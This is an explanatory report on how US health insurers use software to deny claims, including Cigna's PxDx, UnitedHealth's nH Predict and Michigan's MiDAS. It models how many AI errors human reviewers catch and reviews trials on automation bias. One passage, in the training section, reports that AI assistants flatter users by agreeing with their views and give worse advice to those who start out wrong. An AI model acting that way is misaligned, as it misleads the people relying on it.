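Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, has a system called PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") that handles claims for tests or treatments that patients have already had. The news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum investigated it in 2023 using internal records and interviews with former Cigna doctors and executives.

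The system uses a list of tests and procedures that Cigna accepts for particular illnesses. Software turns down any claim in which the treatment doesn't match the diagnosis, then sends the denials to a medical director, who signs them in batches. One former Cigna doctor said it took 10 seconds to sign 50. Former employees said the medical directors saw no patient records, and two of the doctors said the claims lacked basic information such as the patient's gender. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the list, said no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

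Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At three minutes per claim, they would have needed 15,000 hours, which is more than 40 doctors working full time for the two months. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in that period. A doctor who signs 50 denials at once probably doesn't look at any of them individually.

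Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, received one of these denials. His doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency, and a $350 blood test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not "medically necessary". When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records didn't show an earlier deficiency, although the test was meant to find out whether he had one. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test. The second doctor cited his records and still reached the wrong answer, so consulting a patient's records doesn't guarantee a good review.

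Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it created PxDx to pay for certain routine screenings faster, by automatically approving claims with the correct diagnosis codes. It also said it was incorrect that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to give further details. It pointed out that these reviews happen after treatment, so a denial affects who pays and doesn't prevent care. In The Hospitalist's report on a class action against Cigna in California, the company similarly says it uses technology to verify coding.

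A coding check would explain the speed, because a doctor doesn't need a medical record to see that a code is missing. But van Terheyden's letter gave a medical reason for the denial. Cigna also estimated, before adding a test for nerve damage to the list in 2014, that it would deny more than 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid, saving about $2.4 million.

Lack of time is the explanation that best fits the Cigna records, and it was part of the design. Muney said that reviewing each denial by hand would mean hiring many more medical directors, and for cheap tests a full review could cost more than paying the claim. Some of the doctors may also have trusted the list, but nothing in the records shows that they did, and one described the system as "very frustrating". The doctors saw nothing that contradicted the software, so even a sceptical one would have needed the files and the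 time to read them.

There is less evidence that Cigna's medical directors weren't free to disagree. Cigna sent them a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had handled, which could make a slow doctor uncomfortable, but ProPublica didn't report a quota or a penalty.

### UnitedHealth and the predicted discharge date

The best evidence of pressure to agree with software concerns nH Predict, which forecasts how long an older patient will need care after leaving hospital. The tool uses details such as diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function to find similar people in a database of six million patients, then predicts the length of stay and a discharge date. Its developer, naviHealth, manages this care for several insurers and has belonged to UnitedHealth Group since 2020. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT investigated the tool in a series of articles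 reproduced on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page.

In 2019, nH Predict estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, could leave her nursing home after 16.6 days. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying on the 17th day. At the time, according to her medical notes, she couldn't dress herself or go to the bathroom without help. Two days before the denial, a naviHealth medical director had cited the estimate to argue that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. A federal judge later called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative".

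NaviHealth told STAT that it didn't use the tool to make coverage decisions, only to help families and carers plan. The record of Walter's case contradicts this, because a doctor used the estimate to help argue for stopping payment. But this is one case, from before UnitedHealth bought the company, and the doctor might have reached the same conclusion without the estimate.

Another case involved UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance business. Dolores Millam broke her leg in 2020, and the algorithm predicted a stay of 15 days. A couple of days after the predicted date, notice came that payment had ended. She still couldn't put weight on the leg, and staff had to move her with a lift. An outside organisation that reviews Medicare appeals sided with the insurer, but a judge then ordered the insurer to pay in full. naviHealth's targets were for its own staff, so they can't directly explain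 any mistake the outside organisation may have made.

STAT's reporters wrote, in a summary of their series published by the Online Journalism Awards, that naviHealth set an overall target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. Employees were under pressure to follow the projections almost exactly or be fired. Some told STAT that the technology was overriding their medical judgement, especially when patients obviously still needed care.

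For one patient with a predicted stay of 16.6 days, 1% is about four hours. If the target applied to the combined total for 100 such patients, that total would have to be within about 17 days of 1,660, so staff could let one patient stay an extra week if others left early. Each extension would still use up some of the allowance, and a nurse might hesitate to ask for one.

These employees thought the algorithm was wrong and feared for their jobs if they acted on that belief, so they were not trusting it too much. People who contact journalists are likely to be the unhappiest, so their accounts don't show how many colleagues felt the same or how many simply agreed with the predictions. But a 1% target would push both groups towards the same decisions, and an insurer looking only at the results could not tell the groups apart.

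UnitedHealth Group gives a very different account in its court filing, *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). It says that care coordinators, who are usually nurses or therapists, can approve care but can't deny it. A coordinator who can't establish that care is medically necessary refers the case to a medical director. Only these doctors can deny coverage, and the company says they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. NaviHealth has about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors. New medical directors receive eight to twelve weeks of training, which includes applying Medicare's criteria under an expert's direction.

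UnitedHealth Group also says that coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review a patient's stay, although they choose the final date. The forecast therefore has some influence even if no medical director sees it. Suppose it predicts 15 days and the coordinator schedules a review for day 15. She must then approve more days or refer the patient to a medical director, who can stop payment. If she has a target based on the same forecast, she has a reason to refer a doubtful case instead of approving it. The medical director could then judge the case independently, but the forecast and the target would have affected which cases he received and when.

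### Where the lawsuit stands

Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, alleging that it used nH Predict in place of doctors to deny care. In February 2025, a judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrode them, but let two contract claims continue. Those two claims depend on whether UnitedHealthcare kept a promise in its insurance documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

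In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over more documents but left for later the question of whether nH Predict was used to deny coverage. The documents include performance evaluations, pay records and disciplinary records since November 2017 for the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about care after a hospital stay. The company must also produce records of how its internal AI Review Board oversaw nH Predict, but not the software's source code. The personnel records could show whether UnitedHealth rewarded staff for following the forecasts, which interviews with former employees can't settle.

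The plaintiffs had not yet asked the court for class certification, which would let them represent everyone affected, when they filed their *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) in August. The two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence, based on a rule that limits lawsuits over prices that companies file with regulators. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) had moved the deadline for the plaintiffs' expert evidence on class certification to September 14.

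Potter (2026) explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that the plaintiffs based their 90% error rate for nH Predict on the share of challenged denials that were reversed. That figure doesn't measure how often the algorithm's forecasts are wrong, though some posts have treated the case as proof that it does. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, adds that Humana faces a similar class action over the same tool and that Cigna is still fighting a class action over PxDx.

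### What happened to denials in Medicare Advantage

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, gives figures that insurers had not previously made public. The staff examined more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna. They found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care (care in a facility after a hospital stay) rose from 10.9% of requests in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. Its denial rate for all types of care hardly changed, from 7.3% in 2019 to 7.6% in 2022.

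The rise is often linked to nH Predict, but the subcommittee's figures for each type of facility make that explanation incomplete:

| UnitedHealthcare requests | Denied in 2020 | Denied in 2022 | Additional denials in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facilities | 4.1% of 198,453 | 12.6% of 272,687 | about 26,200 |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facilities | 41.8% of 34,546 | 71.4% of 46,395 | about 18,700 |
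| Long-term acute care hospitals | 50.9% of 7,194 | 83.7% of 8,393 | about 3,400 |

UnitedHealth Group says that naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict for rehabilitation facilities or long-term acute care hospitals. If that was also true in 2022, about 46% of the additional denials were at facilities where the tool wasn't used. These figures also count requests for admission, while the lawsuit is mainly about ending payment for patients already in a nursing facility.

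The tool may still have influenced some admissions to nursing facilities. A naviHealth presentation from January 2022 described a coordinator completing nH Predict "to determine optimal" placement while the patient was in hospital. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the document was wrong if it suggested the algorithm decided admissions. But in its court filing, UnitedHealth Group says coordinators have not used nH Predict for any part of prior authorization since May 2023, which implies that they used it before then.

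Humana had contracted with naviHealth since 2017, but its denial rate for skilled nursing facilities fell from 7.1% in 2019 to 6.3% in 2022, while UnitedHealthcare's rose from 1.4% to 12.6%. Hiring naviHealth therefore didn't by itself make denials surge. The two insurers may have used the company's services differently, or UnitedHealthcare may have changed other rules at the same time.

UnitedHealthcare's internal minutes from April 2021 describe a tool called Machine-Assisted Prior Authorization, which pointed doctors and nurses to the evidence in a request. In testing, it cut the average review by six to ten minutes. When committee members asked whether the software might introduce bias, they were told that the doctor or nurse was responsible for verifying the evidence.

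The minutes don't record how long a review took before the tool was introduced. If it took 20 minutes and the tool saved eight, a nurse could finish 40 requests in an eight-hour day instead of 24. She could also keep doing 24 and spend the saved time checking for anything the software missed, but only if the insurer doesn't raise the number of requests it expects her to finish.

The other tool, the HCE Auto Authorization Model, sorted requests into those it could approve automatically and those that needed a person. Early tests produced "faster handle times" and more denials. The subcommittee notes that clinicians still made the denials, but those who used the model denied requests more often. UnitedHealthcare said this was because the model had found evidence against approval that the original reviewers had missed.

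That explanation could be correct. Suppose reviewers deny 100 of 1,000 requests without the tool and 130 with it. If all 30 extra patients failed to meet Medicare's criteria, the tool made the reviewers more accurate. If 20 of the 30 did qualify, the reviewers may have made errors of commission by following the software. The increase in denials is the closest the insurers' records come to showing automation bias, but distinguishing bias from better accuracy would require an independent check of the extra denials, which the subcommittee's report doesn't include.

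In January 2019, CVS expected requests for certain procedures to grow by 16% that year in the division that handled its Medicare Advantage members, and the clinical team reviewing them to shrink from 242 people to 220. If people had to review every request, each reviewer would have about 28% more. CVS was developing software to approve some requests automatically, but one of the main projects didn't start until August 2020 and then covered only a limited number of procedures. The documents don't show how long each review took, so they are evidence of a heavier workload but not of careless decisions.

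CVS's reviewers could also see notes containing the results of its predictive tools when they decided whether to deny a request. The company told the subcommittee that it didn't direct reviewers to read the notes or base their decisions on them. Reviewers who saw the notes may still have anchored on them, but nobody has published a comparison of CVS decisions made with and without the notes.

In tests on nearly half a million Medicare Advantage requests, CVS compared two settings of a model that approved inpatient stays automatically. It counted an approval as a "mistake" if its own staff would have denied the request. The more generous setting had a mistake rate of 2.1%, compared with 1.5% for the stricter one, and CVS estimated that the difference would cost it more than $8 million. This method treats the staff's decisions as correct, so if the model approved a request that a reviewer had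 wrongly denied, CVS would have counted the approval as the mistake.

Humana's records show how an employer can influence reviewers without software. In late 2021, a senior medical director led training sessions on requests for long-term acute care hospitals, the most expensive type of post-acute care. The materials stressed the cost and included strategies for explaining denials. A 2023 script for new doctors stated that the vast majority of these requests would not meet the criteria. The subcommittee found no evidence of how far Humana used automation to deny requests.

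Humana's denial rate for these hospitals rose from 39.9% in 2020 to 61.4% in 2022. Much of the rise may have been a return to normal, because Humana had temporarily relaxed some of its requirements during the pandemic and the rate in 2019 was 57.3%. Still, a doctor who has just learned to expect a denial could be as anchored as one who has read an AI recommendation, and removing the AI would not remove that influence.

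### Michigan's fraud findings with and without people

Michigan's unemployment insurance agency has released error rates for decisions made with and without human involvement, which health insurers have not done. From October 2013 to August 2015, the agency used a rules-based system called MiDAS to detect fraud in benefit claims. MiDAS could issue fraud accusations without any staff member looking at the case.

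The agency later reviewed its own fraud findings and reported in 2017 that about 85% of roughly 40,000 fully automated findings were wrong, as were 44% of about 22,600 findings with some human involvement. The 93% figure in many accounts of MiDAS comes from an earlier review that covered only part of the automated findings. The agency stopped issuing fully automated findings in 2015 and refunded about $21 million.

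The error rate was much lower when staff were involved, but they still took part in almost 10,000 false accusations. How many they prevented depends on the cases they received. Suppose that MiDAS flagged 100 people for staff to check and that 85 of them were innocent, the same share as in the automated findings. Staff would have had to clear about 73 of those 85 people (86%) and uphold all 15 correct accusations to end up with an error rate of 44%.

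If staff had instead received more reliable cases, in which only 50 of the 100 people were innocent, they could have reached the same 44% by clearing 11 of those 50, or about one in five. The agency did not choose at random which cases went to staff, so its figures can't show which scenario is closer to the truth. "Some human involvement" could also mean anything from a full investigation to a single step in the process.

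The error rates don't explain why staff let so many false accusations through. They may have trusted MiDAS, had too many cases or thought they weren't allowed to overrule it. The system also relied on fixed rules rather than a language model, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a modern AI tool would be wrong.

### What insurers have not published

Insurers have not published override rates or the time people spend on files that end in denial. According to Becker's, Mello and colleagues consider the time spent on these files more informative than how quickly an insurer decides requests overall.

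An average review time across all requests can hide how little time reviewers spend on denials. Suppose software instantly approves 90 of 100 requests and a nurse spends 20 minutes on each of the other ten. The average is two minutes per request. Another insurer could report the same average by giving its nurses two minutes for every request, including the ones they deny. Only the first insurer's patients would get a proper review before a denial.

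Time records and override rates together would help distinguish the three explanations for rubber-stamping. If reviewers close most denials in seconds, they aren't reading the files, whether or not they trust the tool. If they spend 20 minutes on each and still accept recommendations that an independent doctor finds wrong, automation bias becomes more likely. If they write notes disagreeing with the software but approve its recommendation anyway, the problem is probably authority. An insurer would also need its records of targets, bonuses and discipline, because a reviewer who expects to be overruled may stop recording disagreement.

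Whether AI has increased wrongful denials is also unknown. Mello and colleagues found no study that compared denials, or denials later reversed on appeal, in reviews with and without AI. The increase at UnitedHealthcare doesn't settle the question, because the company changed its software, contractors and review process during the same few years.

Appeals may become a less reliable guide to reviewers' mistakes as insurers learn to predict them. In December 2022, UnitedHealthcare employees discussed using machine learning to identify cases likely to be appealed, saying they wanted to make the correct decision earlier. The subcommittee suspected that the company might concentrate on denials that patients were likely to challenge. If it did, fewer appeals would succeed even if reviewers made just as many mistakes on other patients' requests.

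Regulators can't easily supply the missing figures. MACPAC found that federal and state officials have limited knowledge of when and how private Medicaid plans use automation, or how it affects access to care. The outside organisations that review these plans don't have to assess whether denials were medically appropriate. MACPAC recommended in June 2026 that states require plans to disclose their use of automation and how they test and oversee it. Federal officials had earlier declined to make insurers report which software they used and who was involved in each decision, because they thought the extra work would outweigh the benefit.

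In January 2026 Medicare started WISeR, a pilot in six states in which technology companies use AI to help review requests for selected services in traditional Medicare. A licensed clinician must make the decision if a request doesn't meet the coverage rules. But the companies receive a share of the spending they prevent, adjusted for quality measures, so the clinician's employer can gain when she refuses a request. The pilot gives Medicare a chance to find out whether she is free to disagree with the software, but Medicare would need to record what the software recommended, what she decided and how long she had the file open.

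## A worked calculation of how many errors human review removes

Without better data from insurers, nobody can work out how many AI mistakes their reviewers correct. But a short calculation with illustrative numbers shows what that number depends on, and how review can add more errors than it removes.

### Errors corrected and errors added

Let *e* be the share of AI recommendations that are wrong, and *s* the chance that a reviewer corrects a wrong one. She has to open the record, see the error and override the recommendation, so:

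*s* = P(opens the record) × P(sees the error, if she opens it) × P(overrides, if she sees it)

Reviewers also override some correct recommendations. Let *v* be the share of correct recommendations they override. Review reduces errors only if *e* × *s* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *v*.

Suppose a reviewer opens half of the records, sees 60% of the errors in them and overrides 90% of the errors she sees. Then *s* is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.27. Suppose she also wrongly overrides 1% of correct recommendations. For 1,000 files:

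| AI recommendations that are wrong | AI errors | Corrected | Added by the reviewer | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 27 | 9 | 82 |
| 2% | 20 | 5.4 | 9.8 | 24.4 |

With the better tool, review increases the number of errors from 20 to 24.4. The reviewer is just as skilled as before, but she has fewer errors to find and more correct recommendations to wrongly overturn. Review removes as many errors as it adds when the tool's error rate is *e* = *v* / (*s* + *v*), or about 3.6% here. The insurer should still prefer the better tool, since 24.4 errors remain after review instead of 82.

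Because the three chances multiply, a low one limits the benefit of improving the others. If training taught this reviewer to see every error in the records she opened, *s* would rise only to 0.45, because she would still leave half the records unopened.

An *s* of 0.27 is not unusually pessimistic. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients. Reviewing claims is a different task, though, so the rate at an insurer could be higher or lower.

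The table also assumes that *s* and *v* stay constant when the tool improves. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), when targets were rare, people missed a larger share of them but also raised fewer false alarms. If *s* fell to 0.15 and *v* to 0.2% with the better tool, the reviewer would correct three errors and add about two, so review would still help slightly.

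### Wrongful denials and wrongful payments

The first table gives the same weight to a patient who wrongly loses an operation and an insurer that wrongly pays a bill. To weigh them differently, we need to know what the software recommended. When it recommends a denial, the reviewer can prevent a wrongful denial by correcting an error, or cause a wrongful payment by overriding a correct recommendation. When it recommends an approval, she can prevent a wrongful payment or cause a wrongful denial.

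Suppose one wrongful denial is as bad as five wrongful payments. With the same *s* and *v*, the net benefit of review for 1,000 files would be:

| Files reviewed | AI wrong | Both errors count equally | Wrongful denials count five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended denials | 10% | +18 | +126 |
| Recommended denials | 2% | −4.4 | +17.2 |
| Recommended approvals | 10% | +18 | −18 |
| Recommended approvals | 2% | −4.4 | −43.6 |

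Reviewing recommended denials is now worthwhile even with the accurate tool, but reviewing recommended approvals does harm even with the poor one. This supports the arrangement insurers described to MACPAC, in which software approves clear requests and people review the denials.

The weight of five is arbitrary. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, avoids choosing such a number by calculating the threshold at which the decision would change. For recommended denials from the 2% tool, review is worthwhile if a wrongful denial is at least 1.8 times as bad as a wrongful payment (9.8 ÷ 5.4). Most people would probably accept that ratio for an operation, though perhaps not for a cheap test that the patient has already had.

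### How many files a reviewer can check

A reviewer with 200 files and a 480-minute day has 2.4 minutes for each file. If a full check takes ten minutes, she can fully check at most 48 files (24%), with no time for the other 152. If she spends even one minute on each file she doesn't fully check, she can fully check only 31.

If she checks 24% of her files, *s* falls to 0.24 × 0.6 × 0.9, or about 0.13, so she catches about 13 of every 100 errors instead of 27. She could check half of her files, as in the first example, only if she had no more than 96 a day.

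Ten minutes per file may be too long for simple files. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes timings from a US state that double-checks food stamp cases before it pays. Experienced caseworkers took under five minutes to check income alone and about 7.5 minutes for broader checks. A reviewer could check about 96 of her 200 files at five minutes each, or 64 at 7.5 minutes each.

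She could catch more errors if she knew which files were most likely to contain them. Many states already use statistical models to choose food stamp cases for review. If she used a risk score to choose her 48 files, and those files included half of the wrong recommendations, she would again catch 27 of every 100 errors.

She could also skim every file. In Lijo's model, the chance of finding an error within *t* minutes is 1 − exp(−*t*/*k*), where *k* is the average time it takes to find an error. If *k* is five minutes, spending 2.4 minutes on every file would find 38% of the errors. Spending ten minutes on each of 48 files would find 86% of the errors in those files, but only 21% of the errors in all the files.

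If it takes two minutes to open each record and find the right pages, skimming finds 8% of the errors and checking 48 files properly finds 19%. Skimming finds more if we leave out that time. A reviewer with short forms should therefore perhaps skim them all, while one with 60-page faxes may do better to read fewer thoroughly.

An insurer might not notice that its reviewers have too many files. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, points out that undetected errors grow with volume, while institutions respond only to the errors they detect. Suppose a reviewer has 48 files a day, checks them all and catches 54% of the errors. If 10% of the recommendations are wrong, she corrects about 2.6 and misses about 2.2. If the insurer gives her 200 files and she still checks only 48, she misses about 17.4, but her record still shows about 2.6 corrections.

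### What reviewers can learn from appeals

Appeals are one way for reviewers to learn of wrongful denials, but most denials are never appealed. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), from the US health policy research organisation KFF, reports that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 4.1 million requests in whole or in part in 2024. Patients or their providers appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the denials that were appealed.

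Out of every 100 denials, therefore, about nine were reversed on appeal (0.115 × 0.807 = 0.093), two were upheld and almost 89 were never appealed. A reviewer learns little even from the nine reversals unless the insurer tells her about them and explains the reasons. If the hospital sent a missing physiotherapy note with the appeal, she can reasonably conclude that her decision was right on the original file. She learns even less about wrongful payments, because patients don't appeal approvals.

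KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives the newest figures, for 2025. Insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% in plans on the federal insurance marketplace. We can't conclude that the Medicare Advantage rate fell from 80.7%, because the 67% figure covers only non-urgent requests at the largest insurers and is weighted by enrolment. Insurers didn't have to publish the number of appeals, so we can't update the estimate of nine reversals per 100 denials.

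### Why the overturn rate isn't the error rate

An overturn rate of 80.7% doesn't mean that four in five denials were wrong. Patients and doctors are probably more likely to appeal when they expect to win, and they often send new documents. Also, when a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, which may encourage the insurer to review appeals more carefully.

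The overturn rate can be very high for some services. HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. Patients and providers appealed 18% of the denials, and insurers overturned 95% of those. The office, the US health department's watchdog, concluded that insurers had initially denied some patients necessary care. It was also concerned about the 82% of denials that nobody appealed, but we can't infer from the overturn rate how many of them were wrong.

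A random sample of denials gives a much better estimate of the error rate than appealed denials do. For HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), coding experts and physicians reviewed a sample of denials that 15 large insurers issued in one week of June 2019 and estimated that 13% of prior authorization denials met Medicare's coverage rules. In the same year, insurers overturned more than 80% of the denials that people appealed.

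The 13% may include some denials that Medicare would have allowed, because its guidance was unclear about when insurers could add their own clinical criteria. But it is a much better estimate of the error rate than 80% is.

Of every 100 denials, 13 were wrong under the coverage rules, and insurers reversed only three of those within three months, leaving ten in place. A reviewer who heard about the three reversals and assumed the rest of her denials were right would think 97% of her denials were correct, when the true figure was about 87%.

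### Can weak feedback keep reviewers overconfident?

*Why Don't They Learn* observes that hiring managers often get no feedback on the candidates they reject and probably assume they were right to reject them. Over time they accumulate many decisions that seem good. Denials that no one appeals could falsely reassure claims reviewers in the same way.

Some evidence suggests that fuller feedback would help. According to *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, weather forecasters, expert bridge players and professional oddsmakers all get regular feedback and show little or no overconfidence. *Contextual influence on confidence judgments in human reinforcement learning* found that 18 people doing a laboratory task were overconfident by an average of 14 percentage points when they had partial information about outcomes and 2.5 points when they had complete information. Those figures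 apply to choices where people stood to gain, and overconfidence was already low where they stood to lose.

Other professionals remain overconfident even though they learn the results. Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, compared 481 American lawyers' predictions with how their cases ended. The lawyers were overconfident, and the more experienced ones were no better calibrated. In *Improving medical residents’ self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, feedback didn't improve calibration among 69 trainee doctors and seemed to make them less confident about the cases they had diagnosed correctly. Weak feedback is a plausible reason for reviewers to stay overconfident, but telling them about their mistakes may not make them less overconfident.

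Overconfidence in the tool could also lower *s*, because a reviewer who expects few errors has less reason to open the record. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer that checked nine figures in each brief. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they really were, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. People might react less strongly, but the model predicts an effect in the same direction.

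### Which of these numbers insurers have measured

Appeal outcomes are the best-documented part of the calculation, but data on them are missing for many people. KFF found no public prior authorization data for the self-funded plans that cover most workers insured through a private employer.

There are a few company figures for *e*, such as Anterior's 6% and CVS's 1.5% to 2.1%, which treat the human decisions as correct. Neither tool recommended denials, so these figures don't cover the files where a reviewer's mistake can leave a patient without treatment. Mello and colleagues say many insurers don't document how accurate their models are.

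The software's error rate can't be calculated from the inspector general's 13% alone, because that figure measures errors among the denials left after any human review. Suppose AI had recommended all of those denials, and reviewers wrongly overrode 1% of its correct recommendations. For 13% of the final denials to be wrong, the software must have been wrong about 17% of the time if reviewers caught 27% of its wrong recommendations, or about 43% of the time if they caught 80%.

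No insurer has published values for *s*, any of its three parts, or *v*. The closest evidence comes from Cigna's review times and from experiments on other professions. There is also some evidence that reviewers add errors. The inspector general estimated that insurers should have paid 18% of the claims they denied. Most of these denials in the sample came from human error in manual reviews, such as overlooking a document, or from faulty systems.

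Insurers could measure *e* by auditing random files, as US states do for food stamps. State auditors re-examine a random sample of cases every month and interview the recipients again. The federal government uses the results to estimate each state's error rate. Medicare's auditors also check a sample of denials, but as of 2022 they didn't calculate how many were inappropriate.

An audit can find errors that no appeal has revealed. After the inspector general asked for one file, an insurer discovered that its system had misidentified a physical therapy provider and that the same fault might have affected 163 other payment requests.

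To be 95% confident that a tool's error rate is below the 3.6% break-even point, an insurer would need to audit 83 randomly chosen recommendations and find no errors. Measuring *s* takes much more work, because only wrong recommendations count toward it. If the tool is wrong 2% of the time, the insurer would have to audit about 5,000 files to find 100 errors and see how many its reviewers had caught.

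## Trials of training and of changes to the review process

To help reviewers catch more AI errors, an insurer can train them or change what they see and when they see it. Researchers have tested several of these remedies, mostly on doctors making diagnoses rather than claims reviewers. Pointing out which answers to doubt looks more promising than reminding people that AI makes mistakes. Some other remedies took extra time, or reduced one kind of error without reducing another.

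### Training in AI

In the 2025 trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. The training covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The researchers left the recommendations unchanged for half of the doctors, and for the other half they inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

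Doctors given unchanged recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given recommendations with errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. This gap is an average across all six patients, including the three for whom both groups had correct advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the errors lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points.

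Twenty hours of training didn't fully protect these doctors from wrong advice. But the trial can't show whether the training helped, because everyone had taken it. Untrained doctors might have lost the same 14 points, or many more. The trial also had no group working without ChatGPT, so part of the gap may come from missing out on good advice rather than from being misled.

General warnings about AI errors seem to do little. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on whether people notice false AI output. In one, medical students who saw the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes followed its diagnostic advice about as much as students who didn't. In another, by Cabrera and colleagues, people read descriptions of where a particular AI system tended to fail. In all three kinds of task tested, they became better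 at spotting its errors and judging when to rely on it. Blanchard and colleagues call this approach promising but say the evidence is limited.

It makes sense that a specific warning would help a claims reviewer more than a general one. "AI can make mistakes" applies equally to every line of every file, so it gives a nurse no reason to check one line before another. If the warning is "This tool often misses handwritten notes on scanned faxes," she knows to check the faxes for those notes.

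Training can't fix every problem, because the software's answers also depend on the person using it. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), 60 people ranked items by their usefulness for survival, then discussed their rankings with an AI assistant. They did this before and after training on either general prompting or language models' tendency to agree with users. In the preliminary results, people who began with worse rankings got worse advice. The researchers concluded that training alone may not be enough. A claims reviewer who asks a chatbot to confirm that a patient has had no physiotherapy could have the same problem.

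In an older experiment, a warning about errors led people to check more but didn't improve their decisions. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to pick the best five of ten job applicants using an AI dashboard that misjudged three of them. In the first of two tasks, people warned about errors opened about 15 pages of detailed information, compared with eight in the control group. They didn't choose significantly better applicants in either task, but they still rated their own decisions more highly. Reminding people that they were legally responsible for the decision had no clear effect on how much they checked or how well they chose.

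The task may have been too easy to show a benefit, since every group chose more than four of the five best applicants on average. But an insurer that measured its training by how carefully reviewers checked or how confident they felt afterwards would have judged this warning a success.

Practice with a faulty system may work better than a warning. Kupfer and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people supervised a simulated industrial process. Those who had seen the automated aid fail during training later relied on it less. Practice files for claims reviewers should include correct recommendations as well as wrong ones, so that reviewers don't learn to reject everything.

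Giving 100 reviewers 20 hours of training each takes 2,000 working hours, about what one full-time employee works in a year. A page listing a tool's known failures takes minutes to read, but someone has to find the failures and update the page whenever the tool changes. That could be hard for insurers with many tools. Mello and colleagues mention one large insurer with 1,000 tools, though any one reviewer probably uses only a few.

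### Flagging doubtful recommendations

The 2025 trial led to a second one that tested a remedy, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 72 AI-trained doctors six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors, and this time both groups received them. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of judgements by three language models from different families.

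The doctors with these aids scored 7.6 percentage points higher, though the true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure. This is still the most encouraging result for an insurer, because the aids improved the decisions of doctors who had already had the training and were receiving wrong advice.

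The aids would help less with some errors in claims. If a hospital's fax is missing the page that records a patient's physiotherapy, three more models reading the same fax will probably agree that she hasn't had any. The traffic light would then be green, and a reviewer might check that file less carefully than if it had no light. The insurer would also have to pay to run the extra models on every file.

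### Withholding doubtful advice

The software can hide a doubtful answer instead of flagging it, and tell the reviewer to decide alone. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2026), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this on 259 clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians decided whether hospital patients struggling to breathe needed treatment for pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Each clinician reviewed three cases without AI and then six with it. About half saw all of the AI's predictions, while the others saw "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong ones.

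These are the results for the conditions where the AI's predictions were wrong or withheld:

| | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

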